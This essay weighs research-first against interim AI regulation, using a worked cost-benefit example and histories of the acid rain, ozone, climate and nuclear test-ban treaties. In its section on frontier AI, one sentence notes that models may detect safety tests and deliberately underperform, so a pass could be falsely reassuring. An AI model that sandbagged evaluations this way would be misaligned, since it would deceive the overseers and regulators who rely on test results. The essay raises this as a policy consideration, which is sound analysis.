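The precautionary principle deals with doubt by shifting the burden of proof. Its best-known weak form is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 UN conference on the environment. The declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments shall not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It does not specify which measures to adopt, and governments agreed to it for the environment, not for AI.

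Strong forms of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof, so that an action's proponents must show it is safe and its opponents need not prove it is dangerous. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that if an action is suspected of risking severe global harm to public health or the environment, nobody should take it unless its proponents show with scientific near-certainty that it is safe.

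The strong form would probably stop frontier AI development for now, because no developer could meet the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. In UN News' *‘The science is here’*, Bengio says that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

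The standard objection, developed at length by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that the strong form of the precautionary principle can also forbid the precaution, because restricting a technology carries risks that nobody can prove absent. AI models that find software flaws are a good example. In 2026 one found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With the help of such models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Banning these models would leave many such flaws in place for attackers to find by other means, while free access would help attackers find them faster. A government that must avoid every suspected severe harm could therefore neither ban the models nor allow free access to them.

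Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this problem by applying their principle only to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery. Most hacked networks recover, so the risks of a ban and the risks of an uncontrollable AI system would no longer count equally. But somebody then has to decide which AI scenarios qualify as ruin, and experts disagree about that.

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. They argue that policymakers should not act on such estimates because there are no past cases to check them against. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but it also means that nobody can establish that the danger is small.

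Advocates of research first can accept most of the weak form. It covers only cost-effective measures, and somebody has to find out what a measure costs and whether it works. They can add that a badly chosen precaution may do harm and that research lowers the chance of choosing one. But the weak form rules out waiting for certainty. A government could not refuse a cheap measure that would probably reduce a grave danger merely because a research body had yet to report. On the strictest reading of "before", research first would require the government to refuse it.

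### What the evidence already supports

The remaining objection is that researchers already know enough to justify some rules. This holds only if a rule against one harm needs evidence about that harm alone, and if the evidence about certain harms is solid. If both are true, gaps in the evidence about other harms are no reason to delay those rules.

UN Secretary-General Guterres seemed to argue against waiting for research when the UN panel published its report on 1 July 2026. He told governments "Do not wait," saying "The science is here" and "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

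However, Guterres gave a different reason for that message. He warned that governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps developing without common rules. This is close to Collingridge's worry about losing control, and it would apply even if the science were poor. Guterres also did not name a particular rule. As next steps, he mentioned a meeting of governments in Geneva and proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI.

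The panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, but its report lists seven questions that the panel cannot yet answer with confidence. The report gives these as examples, so there are probably others. For each question, the last column of the table gives a rule that would be hard to justify or design without the answer.

| Matter | What remains uncertain | Rule that would need the answer |
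|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether gains on single tasks add up to gains for whole economies | Measures to speed up or slow down adoption for the sake of growth |
| Jobs | What shape the effects on employment will take | Limits on automating particular occupations |
| Chemical and biological misuse | How large the risk from non-state groups is, and what could lead to a deliberate pandemic | A ban on models above a set level of biological skill |
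| Environment | AI's full use of energy, water and minerals, for lack of standard measurements | A cap on emissions over a model's whole life |
| Supply chain | The combined effects of mining, chip-making, data work and disposal | Import rules based on those effects |
| Governance instruments | How well existing laws, codes and standards work in practice | A treaty that copies one country's law for the whole world |
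| Individuals and society | How personal use of AI adds up to effects on public life and culture | General limits on AI use to protect democracy |

The evidence is much stronger for some harms. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. Legislators can ban tools made to produce such material, as the EU has done, without knowing AI's long-term effects. There is also a fair case for requiring chatbots to respond safely to users who mention suicide, although some of the evidence linking chatbots to deaths consists of allegations in lawsuits.

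These harms do not depend on the most capable models. For frontier AI, present evidence supports a narrower set of rules. The panel found that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves. This is a good reason to give independent experts access, but a weaker reason to make a licence depend on passing a test, because models may detect the test and perform below their ability, so a pass could be falsely reassuring. The evidence also does not show at what level of capability a government should stop further training.

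Biological weapons are a harder case. The panel reports that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous organisms, but how much risk this adds is still disputed. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. A government could reasonably require similar safeguards from every developer of comparable models, since these companies have already released models with them. Banning the models would require better evidence of how much they add to the danger.

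The best reply from advocates of research first is that a government can know that a harm exists without knowing which rule will reduce it. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. A ban on deepfake apps, for instance, might only push some users towards models they can run on their own computers. Anyone who cites Guterres in support of a particular rule still has to show that the rule would work.

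Research cannot close that gap in advance, though, because nobody can measure how a rule works in practice until someone has adopted it. Bengio and colleagues found the same problem with companies' own risk management: a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how well current practices reduce risk. A government that wants to see which rules work before it adopts any therefore depends on other governments to go first.

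## A worked comparison of waiting and acting now

A government that waits for others to go first accepts some harm now in return for knowing more later. Economists use two ideas to weigh that trade. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the person making it learns something first. It is zero if the information could not change the decision, so a traveller who always carries an umbrella gains nothing from a weather forecast. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

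The second idea comes from environmental economics, particularly Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that an owner could clear for farmland. Clearing can't be undone, while keeping the forest for now means giving up some crops but allows time to find out what the forest is worth. Clearing it later yields 140 either way, while keeping it yields 320 if it proves very valuable and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who waits can choose the better option in either case, but one who clears the forest today can never get the 320. The chapter adds that waiting gains nothing if no further information could resolve the uncertainty.

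### Harm and rules can both be permanent

Waiting looks prudent in the forest example because only clearing is irreversible. With pollution, either choice may have irreversible effects. Damage continues while a government waits, and some of it may be permanent, but companies may also be unable to recover the money they spend complying with a rule.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a case with hypothetical figures. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of a long-lived pollutant. Society can adopt it now, or wait ten years to learn whether the damage per ton is high or low. If society can recover none of the $2 billion by reversing the policy later, waiting is better by $87 million. If it can recover 90%, acting now is better by $98 million. The two choices are equally good when about 75% is recoverable. A longer-lasting pollutant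 also favours acting now. When Pindyck halves the rate at which the pollutant breaks down, acting now is better by $162 million, even though none of the cost is recoverable.

Two kinds of permanence matter for AI. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and a legislature may be unable or unwilling to change a rule once it has passed. Lock-in is the chance that a rule cannot be revised when the evidence changes. It can be expressed as a probability and weighed against the harm from waiting, though people usually mention it as a general worry about early regulation.

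### The example

Suppose a government faces one possible danger from AI over two periods of equal length. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI risk.

- The danger is real with probability p = 0.2. If it is real and unregulated, it causes a loss of L = 100 in each period.
- A rule costs C = 8 in each period.
- A general rule, written without research, prevents half the loss. A rule guided by research prevents 90% of it.
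- Research costs 1, takes one period, and shows for certain whether the danger is real.
- An interim rule is a general rule that the government means to revise after the research. The chance of lock-in is s.

The expected cost of each plan is the sum of what the government spends and the average loss it should expect.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule and no research | 20 | 20 | 40 |
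| General rule, no research | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Research, then a rule if needed | 21 | 3.6 | 24.6 |
| Interim rule plus research | 19 | 3.6 + 14.4s | 22.6 + 14.4s |

Under the research-first plan, the first period costs 1 for the research plus an expected loss of 20. In the second period, the government adopts a rule only if the danger is real, which happens one time in five. It then pays 8 and still suffers a loss of 10, so the expected cost for the period is 3.6.

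The interim rule costs 8 in the first period but halves the expected loss to 10. Adding the cost of the research brings the total to 19, 2 less than research first. If the government can revise the rule afterwards, the second period costs 3.6, the same as with research first. If it can't, it keeps the general rule at an expected cost of 18, which is 14.4 more. If s is the chance of lock-in, the interim rule therefore has the lower expected cost only when 14.4s is less than 2, which means s must be below about 14%.

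The 14.4 is also the value of the information in the second period, before subtracting the cost of the research. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value cannot exceed the value of information, so the freedom to revise the rule is worth at most 14.4 here. If lock-in were certain, the interim plan would cost 37, more than the general rule alone, because the government would pay for findings it could not use.

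Being able to drop the rule if the danger turns out not to be real accounts for 6.4 of the 14.4, and being able to strengthen it if the danger is real accounts for the other 8. So in this example, people who fear AI have slightly more to lose from lock-in than people who think the fears are exaggerated.

### What moves the threshold

The 14% depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

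| Change | Research first | Interim rule plus research | Interim rule wins if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 22.6 + 14.4s | 14% |
| Research takes three periods | 64.6 | 58.6 + 14.4s | 42% |
| Half of the first period's loss recurs in the second | 34.6 | 27.6 + 14.4s | 49% |
| Research may fail, and the interim rule compels disclosure | 31.8 | 24.0 + 13.0s | 60% |
| p is 0.1 | 12.8 | 15.8 + 11.2s | No value of s |

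If research takes three periods and the government has one period left to use the findings, the interim rule saves 2 in each of those three periods. The possible loss from lock-in stays at 14.4, so the threshold triples to about 42%. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same pattern in a climate model, where waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action.

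For AI, nobody knows how long the research would take. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a regulator that wants to keep a leading company's monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Safety research would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. At the rate assumed in the model, this takes at least 17 months with all the company's computing power, and development may last at most 30 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and the regulator could not meet both limits. In Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy, the company does safety research first and then resumes its original development path. Because the regulator has to bind the company from the start, this policy puts research before further development but not before rules.

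The probability of danger, p, matters just as much. An interim rule saves 50p in the first period and costs 8, so when p is below 0.16 it is worse than waiting, whatever the chance of lock-in. When p is higher, the rule is better than waiting if the chance of lock-in, s, is below (50p − 8) / (8 + 32p). Someone who puts p at 0.4 should therefore accept an interim rule with up to about a 58% chance of lock-in, while someone who puts it at 0.1 should reject the rule even if there is no chance of lock-in.

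The basic example leaves out permanent harm because each period's loss ends with that period. Suppose instead that half of any loss in the first period recurs in the second, whatever the government does by then. This adds 10 to the loss from researching first but only 5 to the loss from the interim rule, because the rule has already prevented half the original harm. The threshold rises to about 49%.

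Access to data makes the largest difference in the table. Suppose research succeeds only half the time on its own, but 90% of the time when the interim rule makes companies disclose what they know. If the research fails, the government uses the general rule, at 18. The interim rule is then better unless the chance of lock-in exceeds about 60%. Disclosure accounts for only part of the increase in this threshold. If research succeeded half the time under both plans, the threshold would already be about 28%, because lock-in matters less when the research may never produce findings.

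An interim rule could also slow research. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) uses a two-period model in which some harms appear only when people use AI, so restricting use delays their discovery. Faster adoption can be the better choice even for a regulator who expects it to do more harm than good at first, provided people can stop using the technology later. If researchers can find the harms in a laboratory instead, the case for delay is stronger, especially when adoption is hard to reverse.

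The worked example gives the same result when the two success rates are swapped. If research succeeds 90% of the time without an interim rule and 50% of the time with one, research first costs 26.0, and the interim plan costs at least 29.8 even with no lock-in. An interim rule's effect on research depends on what the rule requires. A duty to disclose test results should be closer to the case in the table, and a ban on releasing models is closer to the case Gans describes.

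The chance of lock-in is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The EU has already amended its AI Act, but one amendment is too little evidence to tell whether the chance is 10% or 40%, and that difference would decide whether waiting or acting now comes out ahead in the basic example. Lawmakers have some control over lock-in because they write the procedure for changing the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, find that a regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast a company may scale up a technology and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Holding the technology back now also keeps open the option of halting it later. But their model assumes the regulator can always adjust the cap, so it leaves out the political side of lock-in.

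In every variant worked here, the best plan with research costs less than the best plan without it, at least when lock-in is not the only possible outcome. With the original costs, doing research first beats doing nothing unless p is below about 1.2%. Both camps should therefore want to fund the research. They disagree about how likely the danger is, how long the research will take, whether governments can revise an early rule, and whether researchers can get the data without such a rule.

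### What the arithmetic leaves out

The most obvious objection is that nobody agrees on p. Gan takes a 75% probability of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as a judgment, not an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject any such figure as meaningless. The OECD chapter allows for cases with no known probabilities and says that waiting may still reveal something about them. That is true, but a government still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

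Looking for a policy that works in the worst case avoids only part of this problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee covers many ways a company might learn and many goals it might have, but their regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful. The thresholds are more useful than the totals here, because two governments can agree that p is above 0.16 without agreeing on whether it is 0.25 or 0.5. Further calculation won't resolve their disagreement with a government that thinks p is 0.05.

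The losses may also have no upper limit. If the loss in the basic example were 720 a period instead of 100, the interim rule would do as well as research first even if lock-in were certain, and with any larger loss it would do better. If the loss were infinite, the method could not compare plans that left any chance of disaster, because they would all have an infinite expected loss. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) cites an earlier model in which AI speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. In that model, whether people should use AI depends heavily on whether the benefit of consuming more has a limit.

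Even an enormous possible loss is a reason for a rule only if the rule makes the loss less likely or smaller. Pindyck's *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006), a survey of the field, reports that possible catastrophes justify earlier and stricter cuts in greenhouse gases only when the chance of catastrophe depends strongly on the amount of those gases in the air. An AI rule that moved the same dangerous work to another country would not meet this condition.

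Another problem is that the example adds up costs and benefits as if they all fell on one person. Pindyck notes in the same survey that moderate warming would probably help Russia and Canada and harm India and Bangladesh. The countries where leading AI developers are based would bear much of the cost of a rule, while the harm from AI could fall anywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a risky technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage.

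Suppose that, in the basic example, one company pays the whole cost of the rule but suffers only a tenth of the loss. An interim rule would cost it 8 in the first period and save it at most 5, so it would oppose the rule even if it knew the danger was real. It would accept a research-guided rule against a proven danger, because that rule would cost it 8 and save it 9. The company could therefore sincerely support doing research first. Everyone else bears nine-tenths of the loss and none of the rule's cost, so they would be better off with the interim rule even if the government could never revise it.

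## Which came first for ozone, acid rain, climate and nuclear testing

Governments have already faced the choice between waiting and acting on several problems whose costs fell unevenly between countries: acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear weapons tests. All four led to joint research and to treaties with binding limits. We can compare them by who paid for the research, what governments knew when they first agreed a limit, how many years that took, and what led to the agreement. Some organised research came first in every case, but governments never waited for it to be complete, and the findings seldom determined when they signed.

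### Acid rain

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned in a newspaper that rain and lakes were turning acid, and he blamed Europe's growing emissions of sulphur dioxide. He had the data because Sweden had measured the chemistry of its rain since 1947, at first to learn how much it fertilised crops. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) reports that when Sweden took the matter to the OECD, most members of the OECD's air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. They changed their minds only when the Swedish delegate pointed out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

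The European Environment Agency's *Sulphur dioxide* records that 11 countries began a joint study through the OECD in 1972. Scientists listed each country's emissions, measured sulphur in the air and rain, and used models to estimate where it travelled. They presented the results in "blame matrices", tables showing how much of the sulphur that fell on each country came from each of the others. In 1977 they reported that emissions from abroad measurably affected the air in every European country.

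A permanent successor, the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP), started the same year. Countries ran measuring stations on their own territory, and shared centres combined the data and calculated the flows. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and voluntary government contributions funded the shared work.

Even the first results changed the negotiations. In UNECE (2004), a history from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, the Soviet negotiator Valentin Sokolovsky recalls that British delegates had openly doubted whether acid rain crossed borders. He says EMEP's preliminary findings at the end of 1978 "put the United Kingdom's delegation in a corner".

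In November 1979, 32 governments and the European Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. The treaty text, in UNECE's *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), sets no limit on any pollutant. Members promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and, as far as possible, gradually reduce it. They also agreed to cooperate on research, exchange emissions data and meet at least once a year.

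This was a framework convention, which Sokolovsky describes as a compromise. The Nordic countries wanted firm commitments, while Britain, France and West Germany had opposed having a convention at all. The two sides left specific limits to later protocols, to be written after further scientific and economic studies. The Soviet Union had been trying since 1976 to arrange a high-level East–West meeting on the environment, and its experts chose acid rain as the topic because the Scandinavians already cared about it. A Soviet delegate might exaggerate his country's part, but IVL, the Swedish Environmental Research Institute, also credits a Soviet initiative and strong Norwegian support.

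#### Paying for the monitoring

UNEP's money and voluntary contributions had never covered EMEP's full work plan, and UNEP planned to stop contributing at the end of 1984. In September 1984 members signed a protocol that required all parties within EMEP's area to pay a fixed share of its costs each year. On the scale that applied from 2015, Germany paid 16.9%, France 13.2%, Britain 12.2% and Albania 0.02%. The United States and Canada, which lie outside the area, could contribute voluntarily.

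That protocol is the closest precedent for funding international risk research before writing rules. It is a binding treaty whose only purpose is to pay for shared science, and governments signed it nine months before they signed any limit on pollution. But they ratified it more slowly, and it took effect on 28 January 1988, almost five months after the first limit on sulphur. Until that limit took effect, EMEP therefore depended on money that governments and UNEP could have withdrawn.

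#### The first limit on sulphur

The sulphur protocol of July 1985 required each party to cut either its yearly sulphur emissions or the amount crossing its borders by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. By 1985 scientists had shown that sulphur travelled between countries and had linked it to the death of fish. A 1976 conference in Norway had reached a unanimous conclusion about the fish deaths, according to the Norwegian research institute NILU. Nobody had yet worked out how far each country would have to cut emissions to protect its own or its neighbours' lakes and forests.

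The 30% figure came from a Nordic proposal of 1983. Dieter Jost, a German negotiator, recalls in the UNECE history that a very simple calculation won officials over during one afternoon and evening in Munich in 1984. Equipment that cleans power plant smoke removes 80% to 95% of the sulphur dioxide, so fitting it to every plant would reduce most countries' emissions by about 30%. Jost concedes that the figure had "only a poor scientific basis", but it was easy to negotiate and check.

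The first limit, and its timing, owed more to German politics and a doubtful claim about German forests than to the good evidence about Scandinavian fish. Jost says that European governments had considered it too expensive to save the fish. Then German magazines reported that Germany's own forests were dying. According to Wettestad's *Acid Lessons* (1996), official estimates of the damaged area rose from about 8% of the forest in 1982 to 50% in 1984, although German scientists knew that the early surveys were unreliable. West Germany, which had opposed limits, became one of their main supporters. Grennfelt and colleagues call the forest alarms "often exaggerated" and say that researchers struggled to establish acid deposition as the only cause.

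Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, lists 21 states that signed. Britain, Poland and Spain refused, and Wettestad puts their share of Europe's 1980 sulphur emissions at about 23%. British power stations sent much of their pollution abroad, and the damage at home was fairly small. Britain was much like the company in the worked example that pays for a rule and suffers little of the harm. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, a legal survey, found that governments in general had responded in proportion to the damage within their own borders.

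The United States did not sign either. In 1983, American and Canadian technical reports had confirmed that acid rain was a serious problem for both countries. Canada wanted an agreement to cut emissions, while the United States was running a ten-year research programme to confirm and extend the findings. Congress capped sulphur emissions from power plants in 1990, as that programme was ending. The delay fits the critics' argument that research is used as a substitute for action, though the programme may also have improved the law.

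The parties to the sulphur protocol together cut emissions by about 48% by 1993. It is hard to know how much of this the protocol caused, because the limit mostly matched what the signatories had already decided to do. Norway had met the target before it signed. West Germany had passed a stricter law in 1983. Soviet planners already expected a cut of at least 43% in the European part of the country, because they were replacing coal and oil with natural gas. Britain did not sign the protocol but still cut its emissions by 37%.

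#### Research after the first limit

The monitoring mattered more for the next rules. In 1988 the members agreed to a protocol to hold emissions of nitrogen oxides, another cause of acid rain, at their 1987 level. The protocol also required them to start talks on further cuts within six months of its taking effect, and to give high priority to research on critical loads. A critical load is the most pollution that a lake, forest or other sensitive part of nature can receive without significant harm, according to current knowledge. Scientists mapped these loads across Europe and used computer models to find the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring pollution closer to them.

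A second sulphur protocol, in 1994, replaced the flat 30% cut with a separate limit for each country, based on this work. Britain and Poland joined it. European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% or more from their peak, though the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe around 1990 caused some of that drop. Research came first initially, but the process ended much closer to the parallel approach, since governments adopted a crude limit and paid for the science that let them replace it.

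### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. That ozone shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Representatives of 32 countries met in Washington in March 1977 and adopted a 21-point research plan, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*.

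The plan had no common fund. UNEP's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981), which reproduces the plan's text, describes much of the work as "the financial responsibility of countries". The World Meteorological Organization coordinated work on the atmosphere, the World Health Organization on skin cancer, and the Food and Agriculture Organization on crops and plankton. UNEP ran a committee to collect and review the results. Industry was involved from early on, and UNEP lists the Chemical Manufacturers Association among those attending the committee's 1979 session.

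In 1977 the experts largely agreed that models gave reason for concern if CFC emissions continued at 1973 levels or higher. But they considered the effects of small increases in ultraviolet light on plants and animals highly uncertain, and they lacked the data to compare the costs and benefits of controls. The committee later prepared UNEP's *An Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impact* (1981) for the lawyers drafting a treaty. The assessment still described the detection of long-term changes in ozone as the ultimate test of the theory.

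The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had already restricted CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, based on the theory and early models. International progress was slower. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, signed in March 1985, was another framework convention, providing for research, monitoring and cooperation. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed that it contained no controls.

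Two months later British scientists reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring, which no model had predicted. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then cut it in stages to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s.

#### How much was settled in September 1987

When the Montreal Protocol was signed in September 1987, most specialists believed that CFCs would thin the ozone layer worldwide over several decades. Laboratory chemistry and a decade of modelling made this likely, though specialists disagreed about how large the loss would be. It was still unclear whether CFCs had caused the hole over Antarctica. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in air circulation or the effects of solar activity.

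Research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole to find its cause during the same weeks that delegates met in Montreal. The expedition ended in October 1987 with findings that pointed to chlorine, according to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. A scientific conference confirmed the findings in November. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, dates the proof to March 1988, six months after the signing. Negotiators worked mainly from the long-term predictions and did not rely on an explanation of the hole. Still, news of the hole probably made them bolder, and IISD credits it with spurring the agreement.

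Governments therefore accepted binding limits before anyone had explained the ozone hole, which shows that effective rules do not need settled science. Advocates of doing research first can fairly answer that ten years of organised work had produced predictions worth trusting, and that without it the hole would have had no obvious cause. The research of 1977 to 1987 was enough to justify a first limit but not to set the correct one.

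#### How assessments tightened the limit

The first limit was too weak. In March 1988 a panel of scientists announced that the Northern Hemisphere had also lost 1.7% to 3% of its ozone. That month the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, refused a request from three US senators to stop making the chemicals. Three weeks later the company announced it would phase them out.

The protocol required members to review its limits at least every four years from 1990, using assessments by expert panels. The first assessment, in 1989, found the 1987 limits inadequate, and in 1990 members agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. After the second assessment found that a faster phase-out was possible, members brought the deadline forward to 1996 and added more chemicals to the treaty. By 1998 the assessors were reporting that the treaty was working.

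Members could move this quickly because they had written the protocol so that they could tighten limits on chemicals it already covered without new ratification. They do this through an "adjustment", which binds every member and can be adopted by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In the terms of the worked example, the Montreal Protocol was an interim rule deliberately designed to reduce the chance of lock-in.

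### Climate change

As with ozone, national science budgets paid for nearly all climate research. In 1988 UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization created the IPCC to review that research for governments. The scientists who write its reports mostly work unpaid.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990. The panel was certain that human activity was raising the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the planet. It was less sure that this warming had already begun, because the warming of the previous century was about as large as natural variation could produce. It expected to wait a decade or more for unequivocal proof of a human effect.

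In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. It set the aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, required countries to report their emissions, and asked industrial countries to try to return to their 1990 levels by 2000. Like the 1979 convention on acid rain and the 1985 convention on ozone, it set no binding limits on emissions. In April 1995 its members judged the 1992 promises inadequate and opened talks on binding limits. The finding that would have seemed to justify this decision came at the end of that year, when the IPCC finished its second report and cautiously concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate.

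The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 committed industrial countries to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average over 2008 to 2012. It took effect only in 2005. The United States signed but never ratified it. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set no limits for developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. China and India had no limits under the protocol, and Canada pulled out in 2011. The countries that stayed in met their targets, counting credits bought from others. As with sulphur, part of the reduction came from the collapse of eastern European industry.

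Meanwhile, the scientific evidence kept getting stronger. In 2021 the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that people had warmed the atmosphere, oceans and land. But the rules had become less binding: under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in the early 2020s than in 1990.

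Better research would probably not have saved the Kyoto Protocol. By 1997 the main dispute was over who should pay, and fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, with no cheap replacement expected soon. Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* reports that the scientists who discovered the ozone hole later remarked on the contrast with stalled climate talks. Climate research did give governments an agreed description of the problem, and emissions might have risen further without it, but it did not produce effective rules by itself.

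### Nuclear testing

Research on nuclear tests had a different purpose. The scientific question that held up a ban was whether one country could detect another's secret tests.

In the summer of 1958 experts from eight countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, met in Geneva to design a system for detecting nuclear tests. They proposed a network of more than 160 control posts on land. Governments then argued about inspections for five years, because an underground test can look like a small earthquake on a seismometer. In August 1963 the three nuclear powers in those talks agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground. Public anger about radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis had made them want a treaty, and leaving out underground tests avoided the question that scientists could not yet answer. The ban took effect two months later.

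The Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, on a Swedish proposal, to work out how countries could share seismic data to detect underground nuclear explosions, which the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had not covered. Governments appointed and paid for its members, who were mostly seismologists, and each country supplied data from its own stations. The group had no mandate to negotiate or recommend a ban. It designed procedures for collecting and exchanging data and tested them in three large international trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

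A ban became possible for other reasons. The Cold War ended, and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in January 1994. In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted other states to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and in return they promised to finish a test ban by 1996. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The seismologists' long preparation helped, because the negotiators could build a monitoring system from methods that experts had already tried.

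The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The required states all had nuclear reactors when governments negotiated the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that small tests might escape detection and that the country might need to test its weapons again. More research in seismology could address only the first objection.

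The states that signed the nuclear test-ban treaty still fund its monitoring system, even though the treaty has not entered into force. The system detected all six of the tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. This research gives governments useful information about each other even without the binding rule it was meant to support.

### The cases compared

Each gap in the table is the number of years from the start of the joint research (for climate, the founding of the IPCC) to when governments agreed on the limit.

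| Case | Who paid for the research | What governments knew | Gap | What brought agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | Governments and UNEP, with compulsory shares only from 1988 | Sulphur crossed borders, but safe levels were unknown | 13 years (1972–1985) | German alarm about forests and East–West diplomacy | Parties cut emissions by 48%, partly for other reasons |
| Ozone | National budgets | Models predicted a loss, but the cause of the hole was unproven | 10 years (1977–1987) | Those predictions and alarm about the hole | Members tightened the limit into a phase-out |
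| Climate | National budgets | A human influence was "discernible" | 9 years (1988–1997) | Voluntary aims were falling short | World emissions kept rising |
| Nuclear tests, partial ban | Governments | Fallout spread widely, and underground tests were hard to identify | 5 years (1958–1963) | Anger about fallout and the Cuban missile crisis | In force within two months |
| Nuclear tests, full ban | Governments, each for its own stations | Experts had tried out a monitoring network | 20 years (1976–1996) | The end of the Cold War and a promise made in 1995 | Not in force |

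Greater scientific certainty did not lead to stronger rules in these cases. Scientists understood the warming effect of greenhouse gases in 1997 at least as well as they understood the ozone hole in 1987, yet the Montreal Protocol worked far better than the Kyoto Protocol. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had the longest technical preparation of these treaties and is the only one that never took effect.

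The conditions for a treaty to take effect mattered a great deal. The sulphur protocol could enter into force with any 16 ratifications, so Britain's refusal did not stop the others. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11, provided those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Under the test ban treaty, each of 44 states has a veto, and research cannot overcome a veto that a government wants to use.

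Three of the four histories also include a framework convention. The first limit came five years and eight months after the convention for acid rain, two and a half years after for ozone, and five years and seven months after for climate. Framework conventions help research because reluctant governments will join when membership requires little of them. Britain and the United States signed the 1979 acid rain convention and took part in its scientific work while rejecting the first limit on sulphur. These conventions have the weakness already noted in Frazier's cycle. None of the three set a date by which members had to agree a limit, and a government could stay a member for decades without accepting one.

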